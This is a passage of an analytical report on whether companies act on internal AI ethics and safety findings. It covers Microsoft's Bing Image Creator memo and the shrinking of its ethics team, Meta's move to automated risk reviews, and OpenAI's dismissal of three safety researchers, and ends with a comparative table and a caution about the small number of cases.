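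The two proposals would have cost very different amounts. A marketplace is a new business, whereas a block on a list of names is fairly simple to build, although it removes something customers may want. The memo also presented the harm as a danger to Microsoft's brand, the kind of argument that some practitioners had described in interviews as persuasive, but it didn't persuade Microsoft to adopt either safeguard.

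In September 2023, OpenAI announced that its next model, DALL-E 3, would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and Microsoft soon began using that model in Bing Image Creator. This may have put a version of the memo's first suggestion into the product, though there is no sign that the memo influenced OpenAI.

By then, the ethics and society team no longer existed. It had about 30 members in 2020, and Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, the month Bing Image Creator launched. In a recording that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that the pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". He said the team was "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 employees.

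Microsoft said it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. That office still runs the company's reviews of sensitive products. Moving ethics staff into product teams could help them notice harms earlier, but they may then answer to managers who want to launch. One employee said the closure left a gap in how Microsoft thought about the overall design of AI products. The recording suggests that Microsoft shrank the team because it was in a hurry to release products, but Platformer reports no evidence that it was punishing the team for the memo.

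### Meta automates most of its reviews

The public evidence about Meta describes its review process but not what happened to any particular finding. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) describes a new procedure, based on internal documents. A product team fills in a questionnaire and, in most cases, gets an "instant decision" from an AI system that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself must then confirm before launch that it has met them.

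Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments this way. It phased in the procedure from April and May 2025, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. Privacy staff might also lose some of their authority to delay launches, according to a report by The Information cited in EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*.

Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions by automating only "low-risk decisions", while people would still handle new and complex issues. According to its documents, however, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. The Decoder reports that products in the European Union would keep a separate review process.

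Automating simple cases can make sense, because reviewers who spend less time on routine changes have more time for difficult ones. Microsoft also uses software to assign requirements. The danger is that some cases only look simple. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes to its products, the software decides 900 of them, and 2% of those 900 are riskier than the questionnaire suggests. Eighteen risky changes would then go ahead without a reviewer seeing them. These numbers are invented, and Meta's real error rate could be much higher or lower.

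A questionnaire is also weakest on harms that its writers didn't foresee, like the keyword lists that some red-teamers use. A human reviewer might miss them too, but can ask questions that aren't on the form.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs among its risk reviewers and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews. The cuts make the move to automation harder to undo, because Meta would have to hire and train people again if the software missed too much.

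### Three dismissals at OpenAI

People who raise concerns may also fear for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say publicly what information was involved.

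Korbak said he was told that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

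Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have good reasons to restrict what staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited. Neither account shows that OpenAI rejected a particular safety finding or released something the three had objected to.

The case is better evidence of personal risk. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if the dismissals were entirely justified, an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safer to tell an evaluator less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining more precisely where the limits on sharing information are, without revealing the information itself.

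### Which conditions separate the cases

The table compares the cases on five conditions that practitioners often mention. It leaves out the OpenAI dismissals because no finding in that case can be traced to an outcome. "Outside scrutiny" means attention from the public, the press or campaigners before the company made its decision.

| Case | Early timing | Power to block | Low cost of the change | Outside scrutiny | Lasting staff |
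| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Product or plan changed** | | | | | |
| Twitter, photo cropping | No, in use since 2018 | None reported | Probably | Yes, from users and the press | No, most of the team went in 2022 |
| Axon, face recognition (2019) | Yes, before development | No | Yes, nobody was building it | Yes, from civil rights groups | Only until 2022 |
| **Advice or reviewers set aside** | | | | | |
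| Axon, armed drone (2022) | Yes, before a pilot | No | No, Axon wanted the product | Little until the announcement | No, nine of 12 resigned |
| Microsoft, Bing Image Creator | Partly, before launch but after the tool worked | None reported | Mixed | None known | No, gone by March 2023 |
| Meta, product reviews | Yes, before launch | Possibly reduced | Unknown | None known before the leak | No, fewer reviewers |

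Outside scrutiny best distinguishes the cases where findings changed the product from those where they were overruled, and Axon's armed drone is the most useful example. Axon's rules kept products in development confidential, so the board argued against the drone largely in private, and Axon overruled it. Axon paused the project within days of the public announcement and the resignations. The board's objections hadn't changed, but many more people now knew about them.

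The cases also fit the explanation that companies act on findings when they have little to lose, though less clearly. Axon gave up little in 2019, and Twitter could drop its cropping model without losing a product that anyone paid for. But it is easy to say a company had little to lose once it has made the change. If Microsoft had blocked artists' names, that would probably look like a small loss now too.

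Early timing doesn't distinguish the cases where findings changed the product from those where they were overruled. Twitter changed a feature that had been running for years, while Axon's board objected to the drone before any pilot and was overruled. Starting early probably helped keep the cost down in 2019, though.

Veto power can't explain the difference, because no adviser or researcher in these cases is known to have had it. It may still matter a great deal, since the people who cancelled OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had the authority to stop its release. Staff retention doesn't explain the original decisions either, because both groups lost people. It may help explain whether a decision lasts, since Axon returned to face recognition after most of the old board had left.

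The pattern could also come from how these cases became public. Twitter and Axon announced their changes, partly because people were already watching them. The Microsoft and Meta cases became public through employees and leaked documents. If a company quietly fixes a product after an internal warning, without outside scrutiny, it probably won't announce the fix and employees probably won't disclose it. Such fixes could be common without the public knowing.

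There are also very few cases. If each condition were decided by tossing a coin for each of the five cases, the chance that at least one condition would match the outcomes perfectly is:

1 − (31/32)⁵ ≈ 15%

The real risk of a false pattern is higher, because several entries in the table are judgements that someone who already knew the outcomes could adjust to fit the pattern.
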